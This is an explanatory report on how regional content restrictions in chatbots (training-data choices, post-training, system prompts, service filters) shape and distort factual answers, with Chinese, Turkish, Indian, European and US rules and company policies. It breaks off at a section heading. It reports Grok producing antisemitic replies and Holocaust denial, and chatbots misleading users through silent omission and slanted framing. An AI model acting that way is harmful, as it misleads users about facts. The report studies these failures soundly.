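# Regional content restrictions in large language models and their effect on factual accuracy

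## How chatbot answers are restricted and how that can mislead

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek let people chat with such a model, and many people now ask them questions about politics, history and religion that they would once have typed into a search engine. One chatbot will describe a massacre that another declines to discuss, and answers vary with the company's home country, the language of the question, and the country, religion or group the question is about.

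Part of this variation comes from content restrictions. A content restriction is any rule, training choice or filter that stops a model from giving all or part of an answer. Nearly every commercial chatbot has some, such as those that stop it from explaining how to build a bomb. Restrictions that differ by region can also affect what readers believe. A restriction may leave a gap that readers can see and fill from other sources, or it may leave a false impression that gives them no particular reason to look further.

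### How a model is built and served

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes model development in stages. Developers first collect text from the internet, then clean it and discard some of it. In pretraining, they run the model over this collection, and each time it predicts badly, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the model's parts act on one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant.

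In post-training, developers teach the model how to behave by showing it example questions with good answers, or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and penalising the rest. Both methods change the model's weights again. The developers then build a service around the finished model, with a chat window, web search and perhaps a filter. The report illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that contains several models and much other software.

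A restriction can enter at four points along this route. The earliest is the choice of training text. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the tools for making AI safe also serve censors. They describe how a developer can drop documents that contain listed words, block whole websites, or train a classifier to remove a viewpoint. A model cannot state a fact missing from its training text unless later training or the conversation supplies it. Developers can also leave such gaps unintentionally. If a government has spent years deleting reports of protests from the web, a company that collects text from the web afterwards will not find them.

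Developers can also restrict a chatbot's answers during post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" to train a second model, whose scores then guided the chatbot's training. The labels followed written guidelines, so whoever wrote the guidelines decided what the chatbot learned to avoid. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that post-training is more than a filter on a neutral model, because it alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the base model already carries the norms and omissions of its training text.

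After training, a service can shape a chatbot's answers at almost no cost with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model. A few words in a system prompt can quickly shift a chatbot's politics. Ball and Hackemann describe how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, changed tone after apparent edits to its system prompt. One instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also set off antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler.

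Restrictions can also come from a service filter, software outside the model that blocks or replaces questions or answers. DeepSeek-AI describes its own filter in unusual detail. After each round of conversation, the service checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the service sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards, and withdraws the exchange if the review finds a violation. Most of the standards cover familiar harms such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. One, headed "Local Policies", requires answers to comply with relevant local policies, laws and regulations but does not list them.

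A filter can greatly change a chatbot's answers without changing the model's weights. On HarmBench, a test of harmful and copyright-infringing requests, DeepSeek-AI scored R1 at 89.3% safe with the filter and 35.0% without it. HarmBench is not about politics, but the same kind of filtering works on political answers. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists watched Yi-large, another Chinese model, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

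Some developers release open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it without the developer's service. Whether a restriction still applies then depends on whether it is in the weights or only in the service.

| Where the restriction enters | What it alters | Travels with downloaded weights? | Depth and ease of change, as Ball and Hackemann rate them |
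|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training text | What the model can know | Yes | Fundamental; moderate to difficult |
| Post-training | How the model responds | Yes | Persistent; moderate |
| Standing instructions | What the model reads before the question | No | Superficial; easy |
| Service filter | Which questions and answers get through | No | Superficial; easy |

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 still refused questions on Chinese politics when they ran it privately, away from DeepSeek's servers. The keyword list and the reviewing model run only on those servers, and DeepSeek-AI advises other companies that offer R1 to build a similar system with their own standards. A firm in Paris that hosts R1 therefore gets the model as DeepSeek trained it, without DeepSeek's filter, and may add a French one. It may also train the model further, as several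 groups have done to reduce its political refusals.

A researcher who tests a chatbot through an API may be testing a different product from the one in the app, even if both have the same name, so the results may not apply to the app.

### What counts as censorship

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, define censorship as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". This definition applies whether or not the rule is justified. It would cover a law passed by an elected parliament to keep chatbots from denying a genocide, as well as a decree that protects a monarch from insult. Musk's changes to Grok, however political, would count only if a government had required them.

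A chatbot's answers alone cannot prove censorship in this sense. An outsider can see that a chatbot declined to answer, but must look to laws, filings or company documents to learn why. Pan and Xu compare models from inside and outside China, and say their study does not establish that regulation caused the differences.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) define censorship without requiring intent, since outsiders often cannot establish it. They call refusals "hard censorship" and the omission of something that most other models mention "soft censorship". This makes large-scale counting possible, but it includes cases that few people would call censorship. A model that says it has no information about an obscure politician may have none. When the researchers asked Gemini about Michael Collins, it replied that there were two prominent men of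 that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the model they used as a judge marked this as a refusal. Their rate of "censorship" is best read as a rate of missing answers, whatever the reason.

Refusals meant to prevent harm also need to be distinguished from political restrictions. Naseh and colleagues use "global censorship" for cases where R1 and its competitors all refuse, such as requests for weapons instructions or sexual material about children, and "local censorship" for cases where R1 refuses and the others answer. In an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, they found that o3-mini-high, an American model from OpenAI, refused about 83%. Many of the prompts asked for something dangerous in a Chinese setting. Anyone who tested only R1 on that collection and counted its refusals would have badly overstated the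 political restriction.

The comparison method misclassifies a political subject as harmful if every developer in the reference group avoids it. Looking at how an answer is suppressed doesn't resolve this, because, as Ball and Hackemann argue, developers use the same techniques to suppress a bomb recipe and a historical event. Telling the two kinds of restriction apart requires knowing what the rule covers and who demanded it.

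### Four things that can happen to an answer

Suppose Dana Orvik was water minister of Karsenia, an invented country, from 2013 to 2019. Orvik's ministry brought piped water to 400 villages. Orvik resigned when a court, relying on bank records and a contractor's confession, convicted the minister of taking bribes. Some supporters called the trial political. A user asks a chatbot who Dana Orvik is and why Orvik left office.

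| Outcome | The chatbot's answer | What the reader takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: the answer declines the request | "I can't discuss this topic." | Nothing about Orvik, and a sign that something is missing |
| Omission: the answer leaves out a key fact without saying so | "Orvik was water minister from 2013 to 2019 and brought piped water to 400 villages." | A successful minister whose term ended |
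| Slanted framing: the statements may be true, but selection or wording favours one side | "Orvik, who brought water to 400 villages, resigned after a conviction that supporters called political." | A good minister, perhaps the victim of rivals |
| False answer: the answer states something untrue | "Orvik retired in 2019 because of poor health." | A wrong reason for the resignation |

One answer omits the bribery, and the slanted one omits the evidence for it. Every statement in both is true, so a reader who checked them one by one would find no error.

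Real answers often mix these outcomes. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship in China, the reply combined omission with slanted framing. It left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and spoke of managing the internet lawfully to create a clean space for the public. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, a Chinese model described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another reply, to a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, disputed that description, stating that no official information in China identified him that way. That statement might be correct, but it would still lead an uninformed reader to doubt a well-documented fact.

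The Liu Xiaobo answer is false, but its cause is uncertain. Pan and Xu point out that a wholly inaccurate answer can result from filtering or blocking, or from a model making up information it lacks. The harm to the reader is the same either way, but the cause matters considerably to anyone who wants to know whether a government or a company is responsible.

### How true answers can add up to a false picture

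Refusals can mislead over many questions, even though refusal looks like the most honest of the four outcomes because the reader can see that an answer is missing. In another invented case, a chatbot is asked 100 questions about a government, and the true answer is favourable to the government for 50 of them and unfavourable for the other 50. The chatbot refuses 30 of the questions with unfavourable answers and answers the remaining 70 correctly, so 50 of the 70 answers the reader sees are favourable.

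The reader learns 50 favourable facts and 20 unfavourable ones. The favourable share of what the reader has learned is 50 out of 70, or 71%, while the true share is 50%. The chatbot has made no error anywhere. In general, if there are F favourable and U unfavourable truths and the chatbot refuses a fraction r of the unfavourable ones, the favourable share among its answers is

F / (F + (1 − r)U).

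With r at 0.6, as here, this gives 71%. At 0.9 it gives 91%.

Refusals skew the picture when they fall more heavily on one sort of question. If a chatbot were asked 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable questions, refused 15 of each and answered the other 70 correctly, the reader would end up with 35 facts of each sort. A chatbot that also answered 70 correctly but split its 30 refusals unevenly would give the reader more facts of one sort than the other. An ordinary accuracy score would be the same for both chatbots, at 100% if the scorer ignores refusals and 70% if the scorer counts them as failures.

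Omission makes the problem worse. Suppose the chatbot answers each of the same 30 questions with a harmless, favourable fact, as in the answer about Orvik's pipes. The reader now has 80 favourable facts and 20 unfavourable ones, all true, and has seen no refusals.

### What disclosure can repair

A restriction is disclosed if the user learns about it at the point where it applies. In the example with 30 refusals, the best possible notice would be that the chatbot declines only when the true answer is unfavourable. The user could then add the 30 refusals to the 20 unfavourable answers and recover the correct balance of 50 to 50, but would still not know what the 30 facts were.

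A notice is less useful if it gives the number of unanswered questions, here 30, but not the reason. The true share of favourable answers could then be anywhere from 50% (if all 30 missing answers are unfavourable) to 80% (if all 30 are favourable). A reader who assumes the missing answers resemble the given ones will still estimate 71%.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the general problem with a salesman selling a sealed box that may contain a diamond. The salesman may say only true things but need not say everything. Boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp than empty ones, and the salesman reports that this box has one. His report should raise the buyer's confidence less than if the buyer had inspected the box, because a salesman with many signs to choose from can find some encouraging ones even on an empty box. The buyer has to consider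 how the salesman chose what to mention.

Chatbot users can seldom infer much from a refusal, because they do not know the rule behind it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30 questions with unfavourable answers and, because of a crude keyword list, 10 with favourable ones. Then 75% of its refusals hide an unfavourable answer. If it refuses equal numbers of both, users cannot tell from a refusal which kind of answer is more likely. Users who treat every refusal as a sign of scandal can therefore be misled. For example, DeepSeek refused Pan and Xu's request for tips on visiting Mutianyu, a stretch of the Great Wall, and they suggest that the cause may have been nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

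The wording of refusals can also mislead. In an example from Naseh and colleagues, R1 responded to a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square by apologizing and describing itself as an assistant designed to give "helpful and harmless responses". The user can see that R1 didn't answer, but not that a political restriction might be the reason. Publishing the rules elsewhere helps researchers more than users. Anthropic, for instance, publishes one version of its core system prompt for current Claude models, which applies in some chats with web search turned off, but not the others.

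Even a clear notice helps only people who see it and draw the right inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player held information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback. Chatbot users rarely get feedback on what an answer left out.

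The evidence on chatbots is more encouraging, though it concerns persuasion, not restrictions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its persuasive effect. Of the 497 people who received that disclosure before the chat, 79% correctly recalled it at the end. In a control group that saw no label, 29.5% reported seeing one identifying the chatbot as an AI. A notice beside the missing answer might work better than one shown before the chat, but the experiment did not test this.

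### Willingness, favourability and accuracy

Studies of restricted chatbots measure different things, and news reports often fail to distinguish them. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* groups most recent research on Chinese models into studies of refusals, uneven sentiment toward political figures, and the internal processes that spread political alignment. The list doesn't include factual accuracy, which many readers will assume such studies have tested.

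Willingness is whether a model will write what the user requests. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-written summary, describes research in which major American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders but readily criticised leaders of democracies. This finding is about willingness, and a model that refuses to write a scathing speech about a president may still give the correct number of journalists the president has jailed.

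Favourability is how positively an answer describes its subject. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a *Fortune* article, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. If the same question gets a more favourable answer in one language, something other than the facts has influenced it, but the comparison does not show which version is more accurate. Praise for a government's railways can be accurate, while the invented statement that Orvik retired because of poor health is neutral in tone but false.

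Scoring a model's accuracy requires a reference answer that the study treats as correct. Pan and Xu listed key components for each question. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey such components. This method catches a biography of Gao Yu that leaves out the arrest, which checking individual sentences would miss, but not an answer that mentions the arrest and then spends three paragraphs justifying it. Noels and colleagues had no independent list of what a description of a politician should contain, so they counted something as omitted if a model left it out and at least 80% of the models mentioned it. Most of their models were Western, which they acknowledge may exaggerate omissions by the non-Western models.

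The chatbot that was asked the 100 questions would score differently on each measure. Its willingness to answer is 100% for favourable questions and 40% for unfavourable ones. Of the facts it supplies, 71% are favourable. Its accuracy is perfect if the scorer excludes refusals. In a safety test, the same refusals could raise its score. DeepSeek-AI, for example, counted automatic refusals by its filter as safe responses, which is sensible for requests for bomb recipes but would be a strange way to grade answers about history.

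## What laws, contracts and company rules require

The documents that restrict chatbots range from criminal codes to purchasing contracts and companies' own promises. They differ in whom they bind and how much discretion they give the company. Some push companies toward refusing questions, while China's most detailed rules limit how often a chatbot may refuse.

### China's rules before release

China's main regulation on chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu summarise it, Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. These prohibitions apply whether or not a statement is true, so they could cover an accurate account of a protest.

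Article 17 applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Before release, their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The regulator counted 238 services that completed this filing in 2024.

Article 21 of the Measures bases its penalties on other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, so a change to that law can increase the penalties for breaking the Measures. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, that raised fines and extended the law's reach over conduct abroad. The higher fines also cover failure to remove illegal content, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026).

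The Measures give engineers little guidance on what to build. Companies can find more in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The "GB/T" in its number means it is a recommended standard, and the American research centre that translated it doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts. But its introduction lists filing among its uses, so a company that wants to release a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

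The standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief or gender. The rest include trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical advice. A Chinese company's safety score therefore reflects both political obedience and protections that most countries would recognise.

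Restrictions begin with the training text. Before collecting from a source, which may be a whole website, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. This rule can also remove facts about permitted subjects. If a company samples 1,000 articles from a foreign newspaper and finds 60 (6%) on forbidden subjects, it must leave out the entire newspaper, including its football results and its reporting on floods.

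The standard also requires that at least 90% of the finished model's sampled outputs be free of all 31 risks. It defines model-generated content as what the model writes before any other processing, so a provider cannot pass this test by adding a filter to its service. If the model fails, the provider has to change the training text or the post-training, and the effects of either change remain in the weights if the company later releases them.

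For testing, a reference appendix recommends that each provider build four collections:

| Collection | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | The 17 risks under core values and discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks | Monthly |
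| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | China's political system, image, beliefs, culture, history, geography and heroic martyrs, among others | Monthly |

The appendix requires at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk. These minimums total 2,500 keywords. Each company chooses how to distribute the other 7,500 or more, so two Chinese chatbots can follow the same standard and still block different questions.

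The last row of the table matters most for accuracy. The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others. A model that declines every question about China's political system would fail. A model that frankly lists the system's failures might also fail, if the tester decides that the answer harms the national image. An answer that describes the system's institutions and leaves out the failures could pass both tests. The standard therefore gives companies an incentive to leave out facts rather than refuse questions, though it does not require them to do so, and readers will find omissions harder to notice than refusals.

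On accuracy, the standard requires providers to reduce errors and bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception usually agree, but they can differ on a subject where the government controls what most people hear, and the standard has no rule for choosing between them.

Providers must publish the limitations of their service on the homepage, in the service agreement or somewhere else easy to find, but the transparency rules do not require a notice beside a missing answer. Providers must also warn users that repeatedly entering illegal or unhealthy content will lead to suspension. Someone who rephrases a refused question several times to find out why the chatbot refused it may risk losing access.

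### How the Chinese regulator enforces its rules

The regulator checks compliance partly through campaigns lasting several months. On 30 April 2025, it launched one against the abuse of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed special campaign*. By 20 June, authorities had removed more than 3,500 AI products and 960,000 pieces of illegal information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results*. The targets included face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels on AI-generated content.

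The campaign also covered political content. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report that two Chinese companies, 360 and DeepInsight, had improved "the accuracy of blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". Another company, BaiChuan, stopped using questionable data sources. The report is unusually direct evidence that the regulator considers political filtering part of a chatbot company's job.

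A larger campaign followed in 2026. Bernama's *China Launches Campaign To Rectify Improper AI Content Production* (2026) describes a four-month effort that included checks on whether companies had registered their models, how they reviewed content and what data they trained on. In a statement on the first phase, carried in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the regulator reports action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of nine open datasets. The regulator credits Alibaba with better keyword blocking and the model developer Zhipu with cross-checks for conversations in which the user's intent reverses after several turns.

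Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that authorities cleared more than 5.61 million pieces of information in the campaign's second phase. The published examples concern material such as fake disaster footage, impersonated celebrities, disturbing cartoons for children and vulgar rewrites of classic novels, so the campaign's totals are not counts of political censorship. The same statement reports that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot now vet their source text closely and strictly limit output that breaks the rules, but it does not list the forbidden subjects. Operators that refuse to correct violations face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

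China requires AI companion services to display notices during conversations, and a notice that an answer is incomplete would be no harder to display. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes July 2026 regulations that require these services to remind users after more than two hours of continuous use and to intervene when they detect signs of dependency.

### Turkey's order against Grok

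On 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to some posts by the chatbot Grok, on the grounds that they insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* reports that the authorities had identified about 50 posts and opened an investigation. Grok itself remained available in Turkey.

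Unlike most chatbots, Grok can reply publicly on the social network X, where each reply has its own address. A court can therefore block a reply as it would block a person's post. Blocking existing replies doesn't change the model, which could still write a similar answer to someone else or in a private chat. To prevent that, xAI would have to change the model, its instructions or a filter.

It is unclear whether xAI made such a change because of the order. The company announced that it was removing inappropriate posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech", but the statement did not mention Turkey, and Grok's antisemitic replies had caused an international scandal the same week. When Global Voices asked about the ruling, Grok replied that it was still running for Turkish users "with a bit more caution". That reply is poor evidence, because a model's claims about what its developer has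 changed are unreliable.

The order counts as censorship under Pan and Xu's definition if a company carried it out. Judging its effect on accuracy would require reading each of the 50 posts. Blocking a vulgar insult removes little factual information. However, a law against insulting a president can also cover statements that are unflattering but true.

### Other laws on speech about the state, religion and history

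Many countries restrict speech with laws that predate chatbots. Article 207.3 of Russia's Criminal Code, added in March 2022, punishes people who knowingly spread false information about the use of the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. A separate Russian law, extended to audiences of all ages in December 2022, bans "propaganda" of same-sex relationships. Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code punishes insulting the Prophet Muhammad with death or life imprisonment, and Pakistani courts have sentenced people to death over messages on social media. None of these laws mentions AI, so a company that operates in either country has to guess whether a court would treat a chatbot's answer as the user's speech, the company's speech or nobody's.

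Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government block online material for reasons such as security and public order. In February 2024, after Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, a minister publicly accused Google of breaking India's rules for online platforms. On 1 March, the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. No court ruled on the matter, but the episode showed companies that a single answer about a head of government could bring a regulatory response within days.

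European democracies also prohibit some statements. Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code sets a prison term of up to five years for publicly denying Nazi genocide in a way that is likely to disturb the peace. France has punished Holocaust denial since the Gayssot Act of 1990. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors expanded an existing investigation of X to include a French-language post in which Grok repeated the deniers' claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. An investigation is less severe than the Turkish blocking order, but in both cases officials applied a general speech law to a chatbot's output.

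Holocaust denial is false, so a chatbot that obeys the French law against it by stating what happened becomes more accurate. If the chatbot instead complies by refusing every question about Auschwitz, it withholds true information from the reader. Bans on insult or blasphemy cannot improve accuracy in the same way, because they protect a person or a belief whether or not the criticism is correct.

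### American purchasing rules

The United States has taken another approach, using government purchasing. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

The principle of truth-seeking requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user prompts them or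 can readily see them.

The order binds agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models function in the private marketplace. A company that doesn't want to meet the terms can decline the contract and keep selling the same chatbot to everyone else. The order therefore lacks the regulatory compulsion in Pan and Xu's definition of censorship. Its effects could still spread to the public if a company finds it cheaper to build one model for all its customers.

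*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Russell Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-26-04, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures to reflect the principles. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It also does not require agencies to apply it to models they obtain under free, open-source licences. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

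An agency that wants more assurance may ask how the developer's training affected factual accuracy, what the system prompt contains and which outputs the filters restrict. It may also ask about any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. An American agency could then learn that a model it is buying had been adjusted for the Chinese or Emirati government. The memo does not require the agency to ask these questions or to publish the answers.

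If a vendor refuses to correct violations, the agency can end the contract, and the order provides for charging the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. The memo includes no passing score or reference answers, so an agency has to decide for itself whether a disputed answer is biased.

People disagree about whether these rules remove bias or impose it, and the order's text supports both sides. In its favour, the order cites real distortions. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when asked for pictures of them, which the order attributes to training that put DEI above accuracy. A developer that removed such an instruction would get more accurate pictures.

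The case against the order starts from its definition of DEI, which includes the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", a fault by anyone's standard. But the definition also includes the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. These concepts are contested but have a research literature, and a model can describe them accurately without endorsing them. The order names no dogma from the other side of American politics. Suppose a user asks why white American families are on average wealthier than Black ones. To comply with the order's neutrality rule, a cautious vendor might train its model to leave out past discrimination in mortgage lending, a documented part of the history, because it sounds like systemic racism.

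The order's operative terms are milder than its opening. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and a model may still give a partisan argument to a user who asks for one. Vought's memo omits the words "such as DEI" when it restates the principle. Axios, in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, notes that the memo uses "woke" only when giving the order's title, but adds that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had described DEI as the order's main target. A company that reads both documents has reason to worry more about complaints from one political side, even though the contract terms do not require it to.

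### OpenAI's promises and the UAE version of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out its policy on localisation, the adaptation of a model to a country's language, law and customs. Local versions may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, the model must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI also promises to identify any information added. The only pilot described in detail, a ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum, is uncontroversial.

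OpenAI's promise on omissions goes further than anything in the Chinese standard, but what users learn from it depends on how specifically OpenAI describes the type of information left out. Suppose Karsenia bans reports that Dana Orvik, the invented minister, was convicted of bribery. The policy's wording allows a notice that the law has removed "information about a criminal conviction", but this would reveal most of what the ban is meant to hide, and the government might object. The wording also allows a notice that mentions only "legally restricted information", which could refer to a bribe, a family matter or a military posting.

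When a law bars unfavourable facts but allows favourable ones, it changes the balance of facts in the answer, even if the user is notified of the omission. OpenAI can keep its promise about balance in such a country only if notifying the user counts as part of being balanced, or if it refuses to obey the law.

OpenAI's work with the United Arab Emirates may test these promises. On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI conglomerate, on a version for the country's government. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. People familiar with the project said the version would accommodate the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who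 worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's.

In February 2026 the version was unfinished and its details were not settled. Albergotti reported only that it "may come with content restrictions", and the remark about the monarchy is an unnamed source's account of what one side hoped for. OpenAI planned to produce the version by post-training an existing model. If so, the model would learn any political line during training, and users would find it harder to recognise than a message from a filter.

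It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether all its promises would protect users of this version. The commitments on the balance of facts and on marking omissions appear under a heading about products that OpenAI provides "directly to consumers like ChatGPT". A system that a government runs for its own staff may not be such a product. Other passages describe the underlying rules as applying everywhere OpenAI's models run. Those rules forbid, among other things, using the models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

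Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Albergotti gives a hypothetical example of how this might work in an unnamed country. If the country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law.

Such a message would be a disclosed restriction, which is better than a vague apology because it names the law as the cause. It would still withhold the facts about gay rights, including what the country's law prohibits, which a gay resident might need to know for their own safety. It could also frighten people by telling them they broke the law by asking, when the law may only restrict what the company can publish.

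### Rules at other AI companies

Anthropic, Google and xAI have published different rules of their own. Under the constitution that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and, by default, keep its own opinions on them private. Businesses that build products on Claude can narrow what it discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why. This would stop a business from hiding a refusal, but OpenAI also promises users the reason.

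Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should present several points of view on matters of opinion, unless the user asks for a particular one. In 2024 Google went further and had Gemini decline questions about elections around the world and refer users to Google Search. Users could see that Gemini was declining to answer, and the restriction applied equally to all political parties.

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. A version from July 2025 told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to look for sources representing all sides. Publication lets outsiders see such an instruction and argue about it. As the apparent edits behind Grok's antisemitic replies suggest, though, xAI can change an instruction faster than most users would notice.

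None of these rules has the force of law, and the company that writes them also decides whether it has followed them. They are more useful as a standard against which outsiders can test its chatbot. If ChatGPT omits a fact in some country without a notice, it falls short of OpenAI's own policy, whereas the rules for Chinese chatbots may encourage silent omissions.

### What governments disclose about their requests

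Published rules also don't show informal pressure, since an official can call a company and ask it to change an answer without citing any law. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to advise on difficult content decisions, tried to find out how often this happens. In 2026 it sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

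The requests were for information on whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or chatbots' replies from AI companies, and whether they had asked for a chatbot to include or leave out particular information or opinions. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the agencies declined all the requests.

The individual replies are more varied than that. Twelve of the 16 agencies said that they held no such information or had no relevant policy. This group includes all six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of the four in India, and Britain's Home Office and media regulator. South Africa's communications department gave no formal response. The other three declined on other grounds:

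- Britain's technology department said that answering would cost too much, and did not reply when the Board narrowed its request.
- London's Metropolitan Police had no relevant policy but would neither confirm nor deny the rest, citing national security and criminal investigations among other reasons.
- India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets, and upheld its refusal on appeal.

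The twelve replies may be true. An agency that has never contacted an AI company would have no records to release, and the lack of a policy does not show that requests took place. The Election Commission's claim of commercial confidence is more suggestive, because it would make most sense if the commission held something confidential, but it could also be a standard phrase. The Board chose these countries partly because their freedom of information procedures are accessible, so the results do not cover governments that offer no such procedure.

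Anthropic's and OpenAI's public reports do not show which answers governments wanted changed. Both companies publish how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they grant. OpenAI also publishes its policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, which includes an assessment of human rights effects. OpenAI says it may tell affected users unless the law forbids it.

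Neither written rules nor a complete list of such requests would show how the chatbots actually behave. The Chinese standard, which DeepSeek helped to draft, recommends testing that models do not refuse questions about China's geography. Yet DeepSeek refused Pan and Xu's question about visiting the Great Wall at Mutianyu, though their test may have come before the standard took effect. No regulation mentions Mutianyu, and the researchers found the refusal only by testing the model.

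## Tests comparing models built in different countries

The simplest test for regional restrictions is to ask models built in different countries the same questions. Pan and Xu did this with nine models and counted refusals separately from inaccurate answers, which helps show whether a restriction leaves users without an answer or with a false one.

### 145 questions about China

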